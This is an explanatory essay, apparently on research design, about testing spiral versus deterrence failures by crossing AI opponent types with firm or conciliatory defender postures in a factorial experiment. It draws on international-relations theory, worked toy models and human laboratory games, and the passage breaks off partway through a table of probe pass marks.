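# Crossing Opponent Type with Defender Posture: An Experimental Test for Spiral and Deterrence Failures between AI Agents

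## Spiral failures, deterrence failures and why one conflict cannot tell them apart

A party that fears attack can make concessions and keep its forces small, hoping that a rival with little to fear will leave it alone. Or it can refuse concessions and threaten to punish any attack, hoping that a rival with much to lose will hold back. Scholars of international politics have argued for decades over which policy is safer, because either can cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. The same question arises between AI agents (programs that choose their own moves in pursuit of a goal) once one of them holds something that another could take. With agents, an experimenter, unlike a historian, can set what the rival wants and how the threatened side behaves, then run every combination.

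In such an experiment, the experimenter sets the policy of one agent, the *defender*, and measures how another agent, the *opponent*, responds to it. A defender with a *conciliatory posture* shows restraint and makes concessions, so the opponent has less to fear from it and less to lose by attacking. A defender with a *firm posture* refuses concessions and punishes attacks, but does not punish an opponent that shows restraint. A *security-seeking* opponent gains nothing from taking what others hold and attacks only out of fear. An *expansionist* opponent gains from taking what others hold, even when nothing threatens it.

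### Jervis's two models

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the argument its standard form in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He described two ways a defender can misread an opponent and paired each with a model of how wars start.

In the spiral model, two sides could settle their differences, but each wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other side's fears. The defender overrates the opponent's hostility and overlooks its own part in producing it. Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) cites Richard Perle, an American defence official, who argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. He reasoned that the arms would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste money if they were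 not. The spiral model adds a risk that Perle left out, since the build-up may frighten a peaceful opponent into hostility. Something similar happened in 1950, when American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought China understood it was in no danger, but China intervened.

The deterrence model reverses the error. The opponent really is aggressive and underestimates the defender's willingness to fight. The defender encourages this by underrating the opponent's hostility and offering compromises, which the opponent takes as evidence of weakness. In his MIT OpenCourseWare notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), Stephen Van Evera explains that the spiral model requires only one mistake, which is the punishing side's expectation that punishment will improve the other's behaviour. The deterrence model requires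 two, because the appeasing side expects concessions to improve the other's behaviour and the appeased side then expects later threats to be empty.

It is tempting to treat the models as rival theories and ask which has the better record. Jervis thought this misconceived. People who quarrel over them, he wrote, mostly disagree about what a particular state wants, and would give similar advice if they agreed on that. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler put the practical upshot plainly in their essay for the *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), edited by Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg: a defender has to work out which situation it is in, and then act accordingly. (The sorting is cruder than the world, since, as Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), a state can be greedy and also seek security.)

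Both models centre on misperception, but an experiment with agents does not require it. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, points out that some spirals involve no error. A state may know that its weapons frighten its neighbour and arm anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. He reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by mistakes. When an experimenter sets the defender's policy, the defender need not hold any belief about the opponent, true or false, so only the opponent's response remains to be studied.

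### Four response patterns, two failures

A footnote in Van Evera's notes also lists the four situations that a defender might face: either policy works, neither works, conciliation works while threats make things worse, or threats work while conciliation makes things worse. He writes of "better" and "worse" behaviour. If we simplify this to whether the opponent attacks or holds back, each situation becomes a *response pattern*, a description of what a given opponent would do under each posture.

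| Response pattern | Under conciliation | Under firmness | If conflict occurs, it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either posture works | Holds back | Holds back | (no conflict) |
| Only conciliation works | Holds back | Attacks | A spiral failure |
| Only firmness works | Attacks | Holds back | A deterrence failure |
| Neither posture works | Attacks | Attacks | Neither kind of failure |

A *spiral failure* is a conflict that a firm defender would have avoided by being conciliatory. A *deterrence failure* is a conflict that a conciliatory defender would have avoided by being firm. An observer can see the conflict, but both definitions also depend on what the same opponent would have done had the defender behaved differently, which nobody can see.

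The bottom row of the table, where the opponent attacks under either posture, is the main reason one conflict cannot identify the type of failure. An attack on a firm defender rules out the two patterns in which firmness works, but leaves two others: the opponent would have held back under conciliation, or it would have attacked regardless. Firmness caused the conflict only in the first case. Similarly, when an opponent attacks a conciliatory defender, firmness might have prevented the attack or made no difference. Critics of a failed policy tend to assume that because one posture ended in war, the other would have ended in peace.

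Even the textbook cases may belong in the bottom row. The deterrence model, which Jervis sometimes calls the World War II model, was inspired by the 1930s. Yet he concluded that a correct reading of Hitler would have led Britain and France to fight earlier and on better terms, but would not have prevented the war, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He was less sure about 1914, and observed that questions about what would have happened cannot be answered conclusively.

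### One log, three stories

The moves in a conflict reveal little on their own, as an invented example shows. Two agents, a defender and an opponent, run fleets of delivery robots from a shared depot and start with six charging bays each. Each can also station guard robots, which can protect a bay or seize one. In round 1, the opponent asks the defender for a bay and gets it. In round 2, the opponent asks for another, but the defender refuses and stations two guards. In round 3, the opponent also stations two guards. In round 4, the defender adds two more guards and warns that it will retaliate against any seizure. In round 5, the opponent seizes three bays.

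Someone who believes in spirals would say the opponent in this log wanted a spare bay so that a breakdown could not strand its fleet. The defender then stationed guards that could take bays as easily as protect them, and later added more guards along with a threat. The opponent struck because it expected the defender to strike. On this account, nothing further would have happened if the defender had stationed no guards and given up the second bay.

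Someone who believes in deterrence will instead conclude from the same five rounds that the opponent wanted as many bays as it could get. Its first request succeeded without penalty, so it made another. When the defender finally took a firmer stance, the opponent thought the warning was a bluff, as the deterrence model predicts of an opponent that has already won a concession. On this view, if the defender had refused and posted its guards in round 1, it would still have its six bays.

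A third possibility is that the opponent would have seized the bays whatever the defender did. All three accounts fit the whole log. They differ over what the opponent wanted and what would have happened if the defender had acted differently. This defender was also conciliatory in round 1 and firm from round 2, so one camp can blame the early conciliation and the other the later firmness. Most real defenders mix their policies in this way, which is one reason an experiment needs a defender that keeps to one posture throughout.

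Jervis also warned against treating escalation itself as evidence of a spiral. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. He thought the mounting threats mostly revealed that the two countries' aims already conflicted, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Historians have disagreed in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that Britain and France blundered into it by answering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

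Learning that the opponent was afraid also does not settle which kind of failure occurred. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982/83) that defenders usually assume the prospect of gain tempts an opponent, when the opponent often feels that it must act or suffer grave losses. He gave Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 as examples. But Japan feared losing its hold on China, among other things, and the United States could have removed that fear only by accepting that hold. This kind of fear does not make an opponent security-seeking in the sense used here.

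Governments have tried asking an opponent what it wants, as the United States did with Stalin soon after the Second World War. Reading the opponent's private messages would be better, but Jervis noted that an adversary that knew of this access could use it to deceive.

### Why the historical record does not settle it

The ambiguity of a single conflict is hard to resolve by comparing many. A researcher could collect a few hundred disputes and compare how often war followed when defenders were firm and when they were conciliatory, but defenders choose their posture based on what they already believe about the opponent, not at random.

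Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that the true chances of conflict are as follows.

| | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking opponent | 10% | 40% |
| Expansionist opponent | 60% | 30% |

If defenders face 100 opponents of each type, judge the type correctly nine times in ten, and choose the posture that suits it, they conciliate 90 security-seekers and 10 expansionists, which gives 9 + 6 = 15 conflicts in 100 disputes. They stand firm against the other 10 security-seekers and 90 expansionists, which gives 4 + 27 = 31 conflicts in 100 disputes. A historian who cannot see the types finds conflict about twice as common under firmness and recommends conciliation.

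If the defenders are instead bad judges, wrong nine times in ten, conciliation ends in conflict 55% of the time and firmness 39%, so the historian recommends firmness. The opponents are the same in both records. If the defenders had chosen by coin toss, both postures would have shown a conflict rate of 35%, and the historian would have concluded that posture makes no difference.

Sorting the cases by type of opponent would help if anyone could do it reliably. Jervis doubted that anyone could, and thought a state's intentions might remain unknowable even if every record were open.

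Historical crises are a biased sample for judging deterrence because opponents choose whether to start them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, two pairs of scholars studied how often a threat to defend a third country had stopped an attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes, although both pairs agreed on definitions. Fearon, in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), argued that better coding would not have resolved the dispute. A challenger decides whether to start a crisis partly by how resolute the defender looks beforehand. When the defender looks resolute, only strongly motivated challengers go ahead, and they are the hardest to stop. Credible threats will therefore fail more often in a sample of crises, even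 if credibility prevents many crises from starting. Lebow and Stein kept the cases with credible threats, which were the ones where deterrence was most likely to fail.

Larger datasets have the same problem. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) uses data on 161 countries over 75 years. It cautions that countries may arm because they expect a war, which makes arms look more dangerous than they are. Even so, it found no significant rise in conflict soon after spending rose, and a 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. The same increase was associated with a 3.6% fall for democracies and a 0.84% rise for autocracies. This split is by the regime of the country that is arming, but the choice between firmness and conciliation depends on what kind of opponent faces those arms, which national budgets do not record.

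### Crossing the two factors

The remedy is for the experimenter to make both choices instead of the players. The experimenter builds opponents of each type, pairs each type with defenders of each posture, and counts the conflicts. This is a factorial experiment, a design that medical researchers also use. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, illustrate it with a trial of aspirin and a fish-oil compound against growths in the bowel. Each treatment is a *factor*, and its active and placebo versions are its *levels*. Two factors with two levels each make four groups, and the researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of them.

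The test of spirals and deterrence has two factors, opponent type and defender posture. Each of their four combinations is a *cell*, and the invented table above gives a conflict rate for each. The *simple effect* of firmness is the conflict rate under firmness minus the rate under conciliation, for one type of opponent. In the invented table, it is 40 − 10 = +30 percentage points for security-seekers and 30 − 60 = −30 points for expansionists. The *interaction* is the difference between the two simple effects, here 60 points. The bowel trial's planners hoped for no interaction because they wanted to judge each treatment separately. This test is meant to detect an interaction, which, as Kahan and colleagues note, takes a larger sample than comparing two levels of a single factor.

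The two models together predict a *reversal*, in which the simple effects of firmness on conflict have opposite signs for the two opponent types. Statisticians also call this a crossover, qualitative or disordinal interaction (the term in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, 2025). An interaction alone is not enough to show a reversal. If firmness raised the conflict rate from 10% to 40% with security-seekers and from 50% to 60% with expansionists, the simple effects would be +30 and +10 points, an interaction of 20 points, but conciliation would be the safer posture against both. A reversal concerns only the sign of firmness's effect, so expansionists may well remain the more warlike type under both postures.

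A claim that the right treatment depends on the recipient can sound obvious and still fail when tested. For example, some teachers hold that pupils learn best when lessons match their preferred style, such as pictures or words. Showing that pictures help everyone would not support this claim. It requires a crossover, in which pupils who prefer pictures learn more from pictures and pupils who prefer words learn more from words. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (2024) pooled studies of the idea and found this crossover in only 11 of the 42 learning measures it compared.

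Two kinds of artificial player can fill the cells. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy so that moves that earned more reward become more frequent. The experimenter writes the reward rule and so decides whether the agent is rewarded for taking what others hold. A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on large amounts of text. The program describes the game to the model in words and carries out the move the model writes. The experimenter can give the agent a type through instructions or further training, but the agent also carries over whatever its training text contained about threats, bargaining and war.

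The experiment crosses opponent type with defender posture to test whether, against a given opponent in a given game, firmness causes conflicts that conciliation would have avoided or prevents conflicts that conciliation would have invited. It does not test whether the spiral model or the deterrence model is true in general. On Jervis's view, that is a poor question because each model describes a different opponent.

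## Working out what each combination should produce

If the two models describe different opponents, we should be able to predict which opponent will attack which defender. A one-line model is enough to do this. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but economists have published closely related models.

### When an opponent attacks

In the delivery robot example, suppose that the opponent decides once whether to attack or hold back. Let G be its gain from attacking, which is the value of the bays it would seize minus the effort of seizing them. G is negative for a security-seeker, because the extra bays are worth nothing to it and seizing them still takes effort. Let q be the opponent's estimate of the chance that the defender will attack first if the opponent holds back, and let L be what the opponent would lose in that case. Let r be the chance that the defender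 resists an attack, and let C be what the opponent would lose from that resistance.

Attacking brings the opponent G − rC on average, and holding back brings −qL. It therefore attacks if

G + qL > rC.

The left side contains greed (G) and fear (qL). *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) makes a similar distinction between a predatory incentive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and a preemptive one, the gain from attacking an aggressive rival instead of waiting for it to attack.

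The defender's posture affects only q and r. Suppose q = 0.05 and r = 0.2 under conciliation, and q = 0.5 and r = 0.8 under firmness. Although a firm defender leaves restraint unpunished, q is high under firmness because it is the opponent's belief, and the opponent cannot be sure what the guards are for when they can seize bays as easily as protect them.

A security-seeker with G = −1, L = 10 and C = 4 holds back against a conciliatory defender, because the left side is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the right side is 0.8. It attacks a firm defender, because the left side is −1 + 5 = 4 and the right side is 3.2. An expansionist with G = 3, L = 2 and C = 6 does the opposite. It attacks a conciliatory defender, where the left side is 3.1 and the right side is 1.2, and holds back against a firm one, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 4.8.

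The table adds two more opponents. Its "incentive" columns show G + qL − rC, so the opponent attacks when the number is positive.

| Opponent | G, L, C | Incentive under conciliation | Incentive under firmness | Response pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | −1, 10, 4 | −1.3 | +0.8 | Only conciliation works |
| Secure expansionist | 3, 2, 6 | +1.9 | −0.8 | Only firmness works |
| Insecure expansionist | 3, 10, 4 | +2.7 | +4.8 | Neither posture works |
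| Secure and not greedy | −1, 2, 6 | −2.1 | −4.8 | Either posture works |

### Glaser's four types

The four rows follow a typology from the political scientist Charles Glaser. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he argued that Jervis's two models overlook some kinds of adversary, most importantly the state that is both greedy and insecure. He treated greed and insecurity as separate features, so a state can have either, both or neither. The spiral model concerns states that are insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model assumes an adversary that is greedy and secure. Glaser avoided the word "expansionist" because a state may want to expand out of greed or for safety. Here the word always means greedy, so an *insecure expansionist* is an opponent that is both greedy and afraid.

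Neither firmness nor conciliation stops the third opponent, the insecure expansionist. The standard prescription for a greedy state, according to Glaser (2024) in *Fear Factor*, is to deter it, but in the table firmness raises this opponent's incentive to attack from 2.7 to 4.8. A defender that was certain to resist (r = 1) but looked unlikely to strike first (q below 0.1) would hold it back, since 3 + 10q would then be less than 4. With q at 0.05, such a defender would hold back the other three opponents as well. Glaser observed that facing an adversary of this kind can call for the same policies as being unsure which of Jervis's models applies.

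Such a defender is possible only if it can protect itself without looking dangerous. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that Jervis made this one of two variables that determine how severely one state's search for safety threatens others, the other being whether attacking is easier than defending. If guard robots could protect a bay but not seize one, r could rise while q stayed low, and choosing between firmness and conciliation would be much easier, so the crossed test is interesting where r and q rise together.

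The match between types and response patterns also depends on how greedy or frightened each opponent is. Glaser treated each feature as yes-or-no for simplicity, but noted that both are continua and that where an adversary falls on them can affect the choice of policy. In the model, an opponent with L = 10 and C = 4 attacks a firm defender once G exceeds −1.8 and a conciliatory one once G exceeds 0.3, so the spiral pattern appears only between those values. With L = 2 and C = 6, the deterrence pattern appears only when G is between 1.1 and 3.8. A secure expansionist with G = 5 attacks under either posture, and one with G = 0.5 attacks under neither. An experimenter who makes the expansionist too greedy will find that firmness does not stop it, and may wrongly conclude that deterrence does not work on greedy agents.

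Glaser also questioned whether a single number can measure insecurity, asking whether a small threat to vital interests makes a country more or less insecure than a large threat to secondary ones. If the product qL is the same for both threats, the measure treats them as equal. But posture changes only q, so the opponent with more at stake reacts more strongly to the same change in posture.

### Why greed alone cannot reverse the effect

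Moving from conciliation to firmness raises q by 0.45 and r by 0.6. It therefore changes the opponent's incentive to attack by

0.45L − 0.6C.

The change does not depend on G. It is +2.1 for both opponents with L = 10 and C = 4, though only one of them is greedy, and −2.7 for both opponents with L = 2 and C = 6. Firmness provokes when L is more than four-thirds of C and deters when it is less. In this model, then, two opponents that differ only in greed cannot produce a reversal.

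This matters because the obvious way to build the two types is to change only the reward for taking what others hold, which compares the security-seeker with the *insecure* expansionist. Firmness makes the security-seeker attack when it would otherwise hold back, but it makes no difference to the insecure expansionist, which attacks either way.

Real agents do not follow a threshold exactly, but adding noise does not fix the design. Suppose the chance of attack follows the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the incentive, so that an opponent with an incentive of zero attacks half the time. Firmness then raises the security-seeker's attack rate from 21% to 69% and the insecure expansionist's from 94% to 99%. The simple effects differ by more than 40 points, which is a large interaction, but both are positive. The effect reverses with the secure expansionist, whose attack rate falls from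 87% to 31%.

Greed still matters because it determines which side of the threshold an opponent starts on. An opponent with G at or below zero can never show the deterrence pattern. It would attack a conciliatory defender only if 0.05L exceeded 0.2C, meaning L was more than four times C, and firmness would then provoke it further. A deterrence failure therefore requires an opponent that is both greedy and fairly secure. A spiral failure can still occur with a slightly greedy opponent. For example, an opponent with G = 0.2, L = 10 and C = 4 attacks only under firmness.

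Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive a similar condition from a game in which two players each hold part of a territory and may demand more. If one demands and the other gives way, land changes hands. If both demand, or one demands and the other refuses, they fight. A player that expects a hawkish rival becomes more hawkish itself when moving first brings a large advantage and fighting does little harm. Otherwise it becomes more cautious. The condition for becoming more hawkish is close to L being large relative to C.

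Suppose two equally strong players start with half the territory each and value land by the square root of their share, so half is worth about 0.71 of the whole. The formulas imply that if fighting reduces a player's payoff by more than about 0.21 of the whole territory's value, a hawkish rival always induces caution. When the reduction is 0.1, a hawkish rival provokes the player if moving first raises the player's chance of winning from 50% to at least about 79%.

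Baliga and Sjöström offer this as an answer to Jervis's question of when each model applies. Jervis's own answer depended mainly on what the opponent wants, while theirs depends largely on the costs of fighting and the advantage of moving first, which an experimenter may have written into the rules of the game. If the rules give every player the same L and C, they also determine whether firmness provokes or deters, and changing what the opponent wants will not reverse that.

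Arming may not push L and C in a helpful direction either. Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that weapons deter attack by making conflict worse for the attacker, but also make a surprise attack worse for its victim, which increases the temptation to strike first. Either effect can dominate as stocks of weapons grow. They suggest that semi-automatic guns may destabilise a rivalry that nuclear bombs would keep peaceful.

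### Where the derivation could fail

The spiral half of the prediction depends on the opponent believing that a firm defender may strike first. If the opponent knows the defender won't strike first, q is zero under both postures, and firmness lowers the incentive by 0.6C, which deters everyone. An agent may learn this by playing thousands of games against a defender that never attacks first. The model assumes a value for q, whereas in Andrew Kydd's trust game each side infers the other's motives from its moves.

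The opponent must also gain protection by striking first. The term qL assumes that an attack removes the whole danger of being attacked. If it removed only half, the security-seeker's change under firmness would be 2.25 − 2.4 = −0.15, and it would hold back under both postures. Similarly, in the game that Baliga and Sjöström analyse, an aggressive rival never provokes if moving first brings no advantage. They add that this result depends on how attacks work, because in their game a player that makes no demand can always avoid a fight by giving way. If players instead feared surprise attacks that led straight to conflict, an aggressive rival could provoke even when the cost of fighting was high, provided that moving first brought a large advantage.

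An earlier paper by the same economists challenges the result about greed more directly. In the model above, the opponent keeps its gain even if the defender resists. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), a player gains from aggression only if the other side is peaceful. This gain, μ, measures greed, and the loss from being attacked while peaceful, d, measures fear. Replacing a peaceful rival with a hawkish one changes the incentive to be aggressive by d − μ. Baliga and Sjöström mostly assume that d is larger than μ, so hawkishness provokes aggression. But if μ is larger than d, hawkishness deters aggression, so a change in greed alone can reverse the effect of hawkishness.

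The illustrative model can include this. Suppose the bays are worth V to the opponent, seizing them takes effort worth 1, and resistance denies it the bays. Firmness then changes the incentive to attack by 0.45L − 0.6(C + V). For the insecure expansionist, with V = 4, the change is −0.3, which lowers its incentive from 1.9 to 1.6. On the logistic curve, its attack rate falls from 87% to 83%, while the security-seeker's still rises from 21% to 69%. This reversal is weak, and an experiment could easily miss it.

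An opponent that differs from the security-seeker only in being greedier still attacks the firm defender more often. Extra greed adds to the reasons for attacking under each posture, whether or not resistance denies the prize. So if an expansionist attacks firm defenders *less* often than a security-seeker does, the two must differ in something besides greed.

The model also holds G fixed, but real motives may change. Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state seeking only security may come to value expansion as a means to safety if it faces a greedy adversary. A firm posture that looks greedy could therefore raise G as well as q. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not vary with the type of adversary, and he agreed that a better treatment would need a game with several periods.

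Playing over several periods can also change behaviour. In a two-period example from Baliga and Sjöström, a player that loses land becomes more aggressive in the next period. Players that ignore the future each challenge with a probability of 20% in the first period, while players that give the future full weight don't challenge at all in that period, because gaining land would make their neighbour more dangerous in the next. An expansionist that plans ahead may therefore look peaceful for much of a long game, and its restraint may have little to do with the defender's posture.

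### Conflict rates and the trouble with averages

An experimenter can observe conflict rates but not incentives. The calculations from here on use the invented rates below, which are true long-run rates, free of the chance variation that statistical tests are needed to handle.

| | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender | Simple effect of firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking opponent | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
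| Expansionist opponent | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Even mix of the two | 45% | 45% | 0 |

This is a reversal with an interaction of 60 points, as in the earlier invented table. The expansionist is also less likely than the security-seeker to fight a firm defender (40% versus 50%), so by the argument above, greed cannot be the only difference between them. This expansionist must also have less to fear from a firm defender, or more to lose from its resistance.

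In the bottom row the two effects cancel, as they did for the historian whose defenders chose by coin toss. A researcher who assigns postures at random but forgets to record the opponent's type will make the same mistake. Running more games would not help, because the true average effect is zero.

The average effect of firmness is zero only for this mix. If a share s of the opponents are security-seekers, the average effect is 30s − 30(1 − s), or 60s − 30 points. A laboratory whose opponents are three-quarters security-seekers will find that firmness raises the conflict rate by 15 points, while one whose opponents are three-quarters expansionists will find that it lowers the rate by 15. Both results are correct for the mix tested, but neither predicts how any single opponent will respond.

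Averaging over postures also hides the effect of posture. Security-seekers fight in 35% of games and expansionists in 55%, so a researcher who looked only at the two averages would report that type matters and posture does not. A defender that therefore kept to one posture would face conflict in 45% of its games against an even mix of the two types. If it could tell the types apart and chose the better posture for each, the rate would fall to 30%, whereas choosing the worse posture for each would raise it to 60%.

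## Building the two kinds of opponent and checking them

An experimenter can find a reversal only if the opponents' labels match their actual types. With the invented rates above, if one opponent in ten under each label belongs to the other type, the measured effects of firmness fall from 30 points in each direction to 24, and the interaction from 60 points to 48. If one in four does, the interaction falls to 30. The experimenter therefore needs a way to give opponents their type and a separate way to confirm it before the main test.

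### Kydd's reassurance game

The best model to copy is a laboratory experiment with people, based on a game from Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). The paper argued that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, then choose again. A *benign* player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, and a *hostile* player would rather exploit. Each player knows its own type but only the probability that the other is benign, which Kydd calls trust. Here, benign players are security-seeking, hostile players are expansionist, and to defect is to attack.

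Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for money, and collected 8,046 observations. Before each game they randomly paired the players and assigned each a type. They told each player their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other player was benign. The second round paid as follows.

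| What the player and its partner do | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $0 |

The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, which set the *stakes* of that round.

Nothing follows the second round, so each player only has to compare its average earnings from cooperating and from defecting. Let p be the probability a player assigns to its partner cooperating. A benign player expects to earn p dollars by cooperating and 0.67p + 0.33(1 − p) by defecting, so it does better to cooperate when p is above one half. A hostile player expects to earn 0.67p by cooperating and p + 0.33(1 − p) by defecting. Defecting is better by $0.33 whatever p is, so a hostile player defects unless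 it expects to lose more than about $0.33 in punishment.

### Expansionists that imitate security-seekers

The first round is harder to interpret, because a hostile player may cooperate to win trust and exploit it later. Suppose that benign players cooperate in round two only with partners who cooperated in round one, and let t be the chance that the partner is benign. Imitating a benign player costs a hostile one $0.33 times the stakes, but gives it a chance t of gaining $0.67 in round two by facing a cooperator instead of a defector. Imitation therefore pays when the stakes are below 2t, which is about 0.67 if one player in three is benign.

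Benign players also have a limit, since with the same t of one third they gain on average from first-round cooperation only if the stakes are below 2. When the stakes are between 0.67 and 2, only benign players should cooperate, so cooperating reveals that a player is benign. Kydd concluded, optimistically, that such a range exists however little the players trust each other. But it can be very narrow. If only one player in ten is benign, the same calculation puts it between 0.2 and 0.25.

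People behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though less sharply. Hostile players cooperated much less often once the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated at about the same rate until the stakes passed 0.6, then cooperated less. Benign players made under 60% of the first-round cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, as the three trust levels would give on average, a cooperative first move at the lowest stakes was very weak evidence that the player was benign.

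Growing power gives an expansionist another reason to wait. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state with incompatible goals will often cooperate while it is weak, because early aggression would provoke others into stopping its rise. American observers in the early 2000s therefore could not learn much from China's cooperation, since even a hostile China would have cooperated. Yoder adds that the greediest states press their demands at once instead of hiding their goals. This complicates the crossed test, because firmness may not stop the extremely greedy opponents that are easiest to identify, while the moderately greedy ones it could deter have more reason to look peaceful.

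An experimenter should therefore ignore good behaviour in early, low-stakes rounds when checking an opponent's type. The check should be a single decision with stakes at least as large as those of the main game, and the opponent should know that nothing later depends on it.

### Why paying for a type does not create it

Yoder and Haynes set each player's payoffs but could not control how players saw their partners. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more, given how the other participants actually played. For instance, when trust was high and the stakes were 0.6, a player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting.

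When initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Under the most favourable combination of trust and stakes, the success rate was still only 54%. Yoder and Haynes attribute much of the failure to pessimism, though they allow that some players may simply have disliked risk. After seeing a partner cooperate, benign players who defected when they should have cooperated raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for those who cooperated. The players who wrongly defected also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

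If players like these served as the security-seekers in a crossed test, many would attack even a conciliatory defender. Firmness could then provoke fewer additional attacks, and the experimenter might conclude that spirals are rare when in fact the opponents were too frightened for any posture to reassure.

### Separating greed from fear

Both types in this experiment lose $0.33 if they cooperate with a defector instead of defecting too. The hostile player is therefore afraid as well as greedy, which makes it an insecure expansionist in Glaser's typology.

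These payments cannot produce a reversal if the defender fines both types equally. A hostile player always gains $0.33 by defecting, while a benign player gains that much only if it is certain that its partner will defect, and gains less otherwise. Any expected fine large enough to stop the hostile player will therefore also stop the benign one, however much it fears its partner.

The remedy is to vary the loss from being exploited separately from the gain from exploiting. The next table does this with invented payments. As in the earlier model, the opponent expects the defender to defect with a 5% chance under conciliation and a 50% chance under firmness. The defender also fines a defecting opponent $0.50, 20% of the time under conciliation and 80% under firmness, so the expected fines are $0.10 and $0.40. The last two columns show the opponent's average gain from defecting, after the fine,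 and the opponent defects when that gain is positive.

| Opponent | Both cooperate | It exploits the defender | Both defect | The defender exploits it | Gain under conciliation | Gain under firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | −$1.00 | −$0.35 | +$0.10 |
| Secure expansionist | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0.33 | +$0.22 | −$0.23 |
| Insecure expansionist | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | −$1.00 | +$0.28 | +$0.43 |

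For a security-seeker facing a firm defender, defecting costs $0.33 if the defender cooperates and saves $1.33 if the defender defects. At even odds, defecting gains the security-seeker an average of $0.50, or $0.10 after subtracting the expected fine of $0.40.

The third opponent, the insecure expansionist, is worth building even though neither posture stops it. The security-seeker and the secure expansionist differ in both greed and fear, so an experimenter who tests only those two may find a reversal without learning which difference produced it. The insecure expansionist differs from the security-seeker only in greed and from the secure expansionist only in fear.

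### Two probes

A *probe* is a short test outside the main game that isolates one motive. The first probe offers the opponent an unguarded prize when nothing threatens the opponent. In the robot depot, the prize could be a spare charging bay belonging to a defender that cannot retaliate. Fear and deterrence are absent, so only greed can make the opponent take the bay. Taking it should require a little effort, because an agent that places no value on the bay might otherwise take it half the time by chance.

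The second probe tests how the opponent responds to a visible threat when it has no territory to win. The defender may strike at any moment, and the opponent can strike first to disable it, at a small loss to itself and with no gain in bays. The experimenter compares how often the opponent strikes this defender with how often it strikes a harmless one. A security-seeker should strike the threatening defender much more often, while a secure expansionist should strike both at about the same rate.

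Psychologists have run a very similar experiment on people. In the preemptive strike game, which Simunovic and colleagues introduced in 2013, two players each receive 1,500 yen and see a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer respond. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, 1 player in 26 pressed it, compared with almost half the players when both buttons worked. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the two-button version with 176 students, but cut the starting sum to 1,000 yen and the damage to 500. Only 19.3% pressed, which suggests that the threatened loss has to be large before fear leads people to strike.

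Two details of the same experiment are worth copying. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent", which might have suggested how to behave. Afterwards, the students also rated how satisfying they would find each outcome. Of the 34 who had pressed the button, only five rated a successful first strike above mutual restraint, which supports the view that most pressed out of fear.

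Stanford's business school describes Halevy's version of the game, in which players earn $3 each if nobody attacks and the first attacker gets $2.50. Since a successful attack pays less than peace, an attack is hard to attribute to greed.

The experimenter needs to set the size of the threat with some care. In the earlier robot model, the security-seeker stands to lose 10 and the secure expansionist 2. If striking first means losing 1 and gaining nothing, the security-seeker strikes when it puts the danger above 10%, and the secure expansionist when it puts it above 50%. A 30% danger makes only the security-seeker strike, but a 60% danger makes both strike, and the experimenter would then mistake a secure opponent for an insecure one.

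### Pass marks

The experimenter should set the pass marks before running the probes. The marks below are reasonable starting values, but they are not an established standard.

| Opponent | Takes the unguarded prize | Rise in first strikes under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | In at most 10% of runs | At least 40 points |
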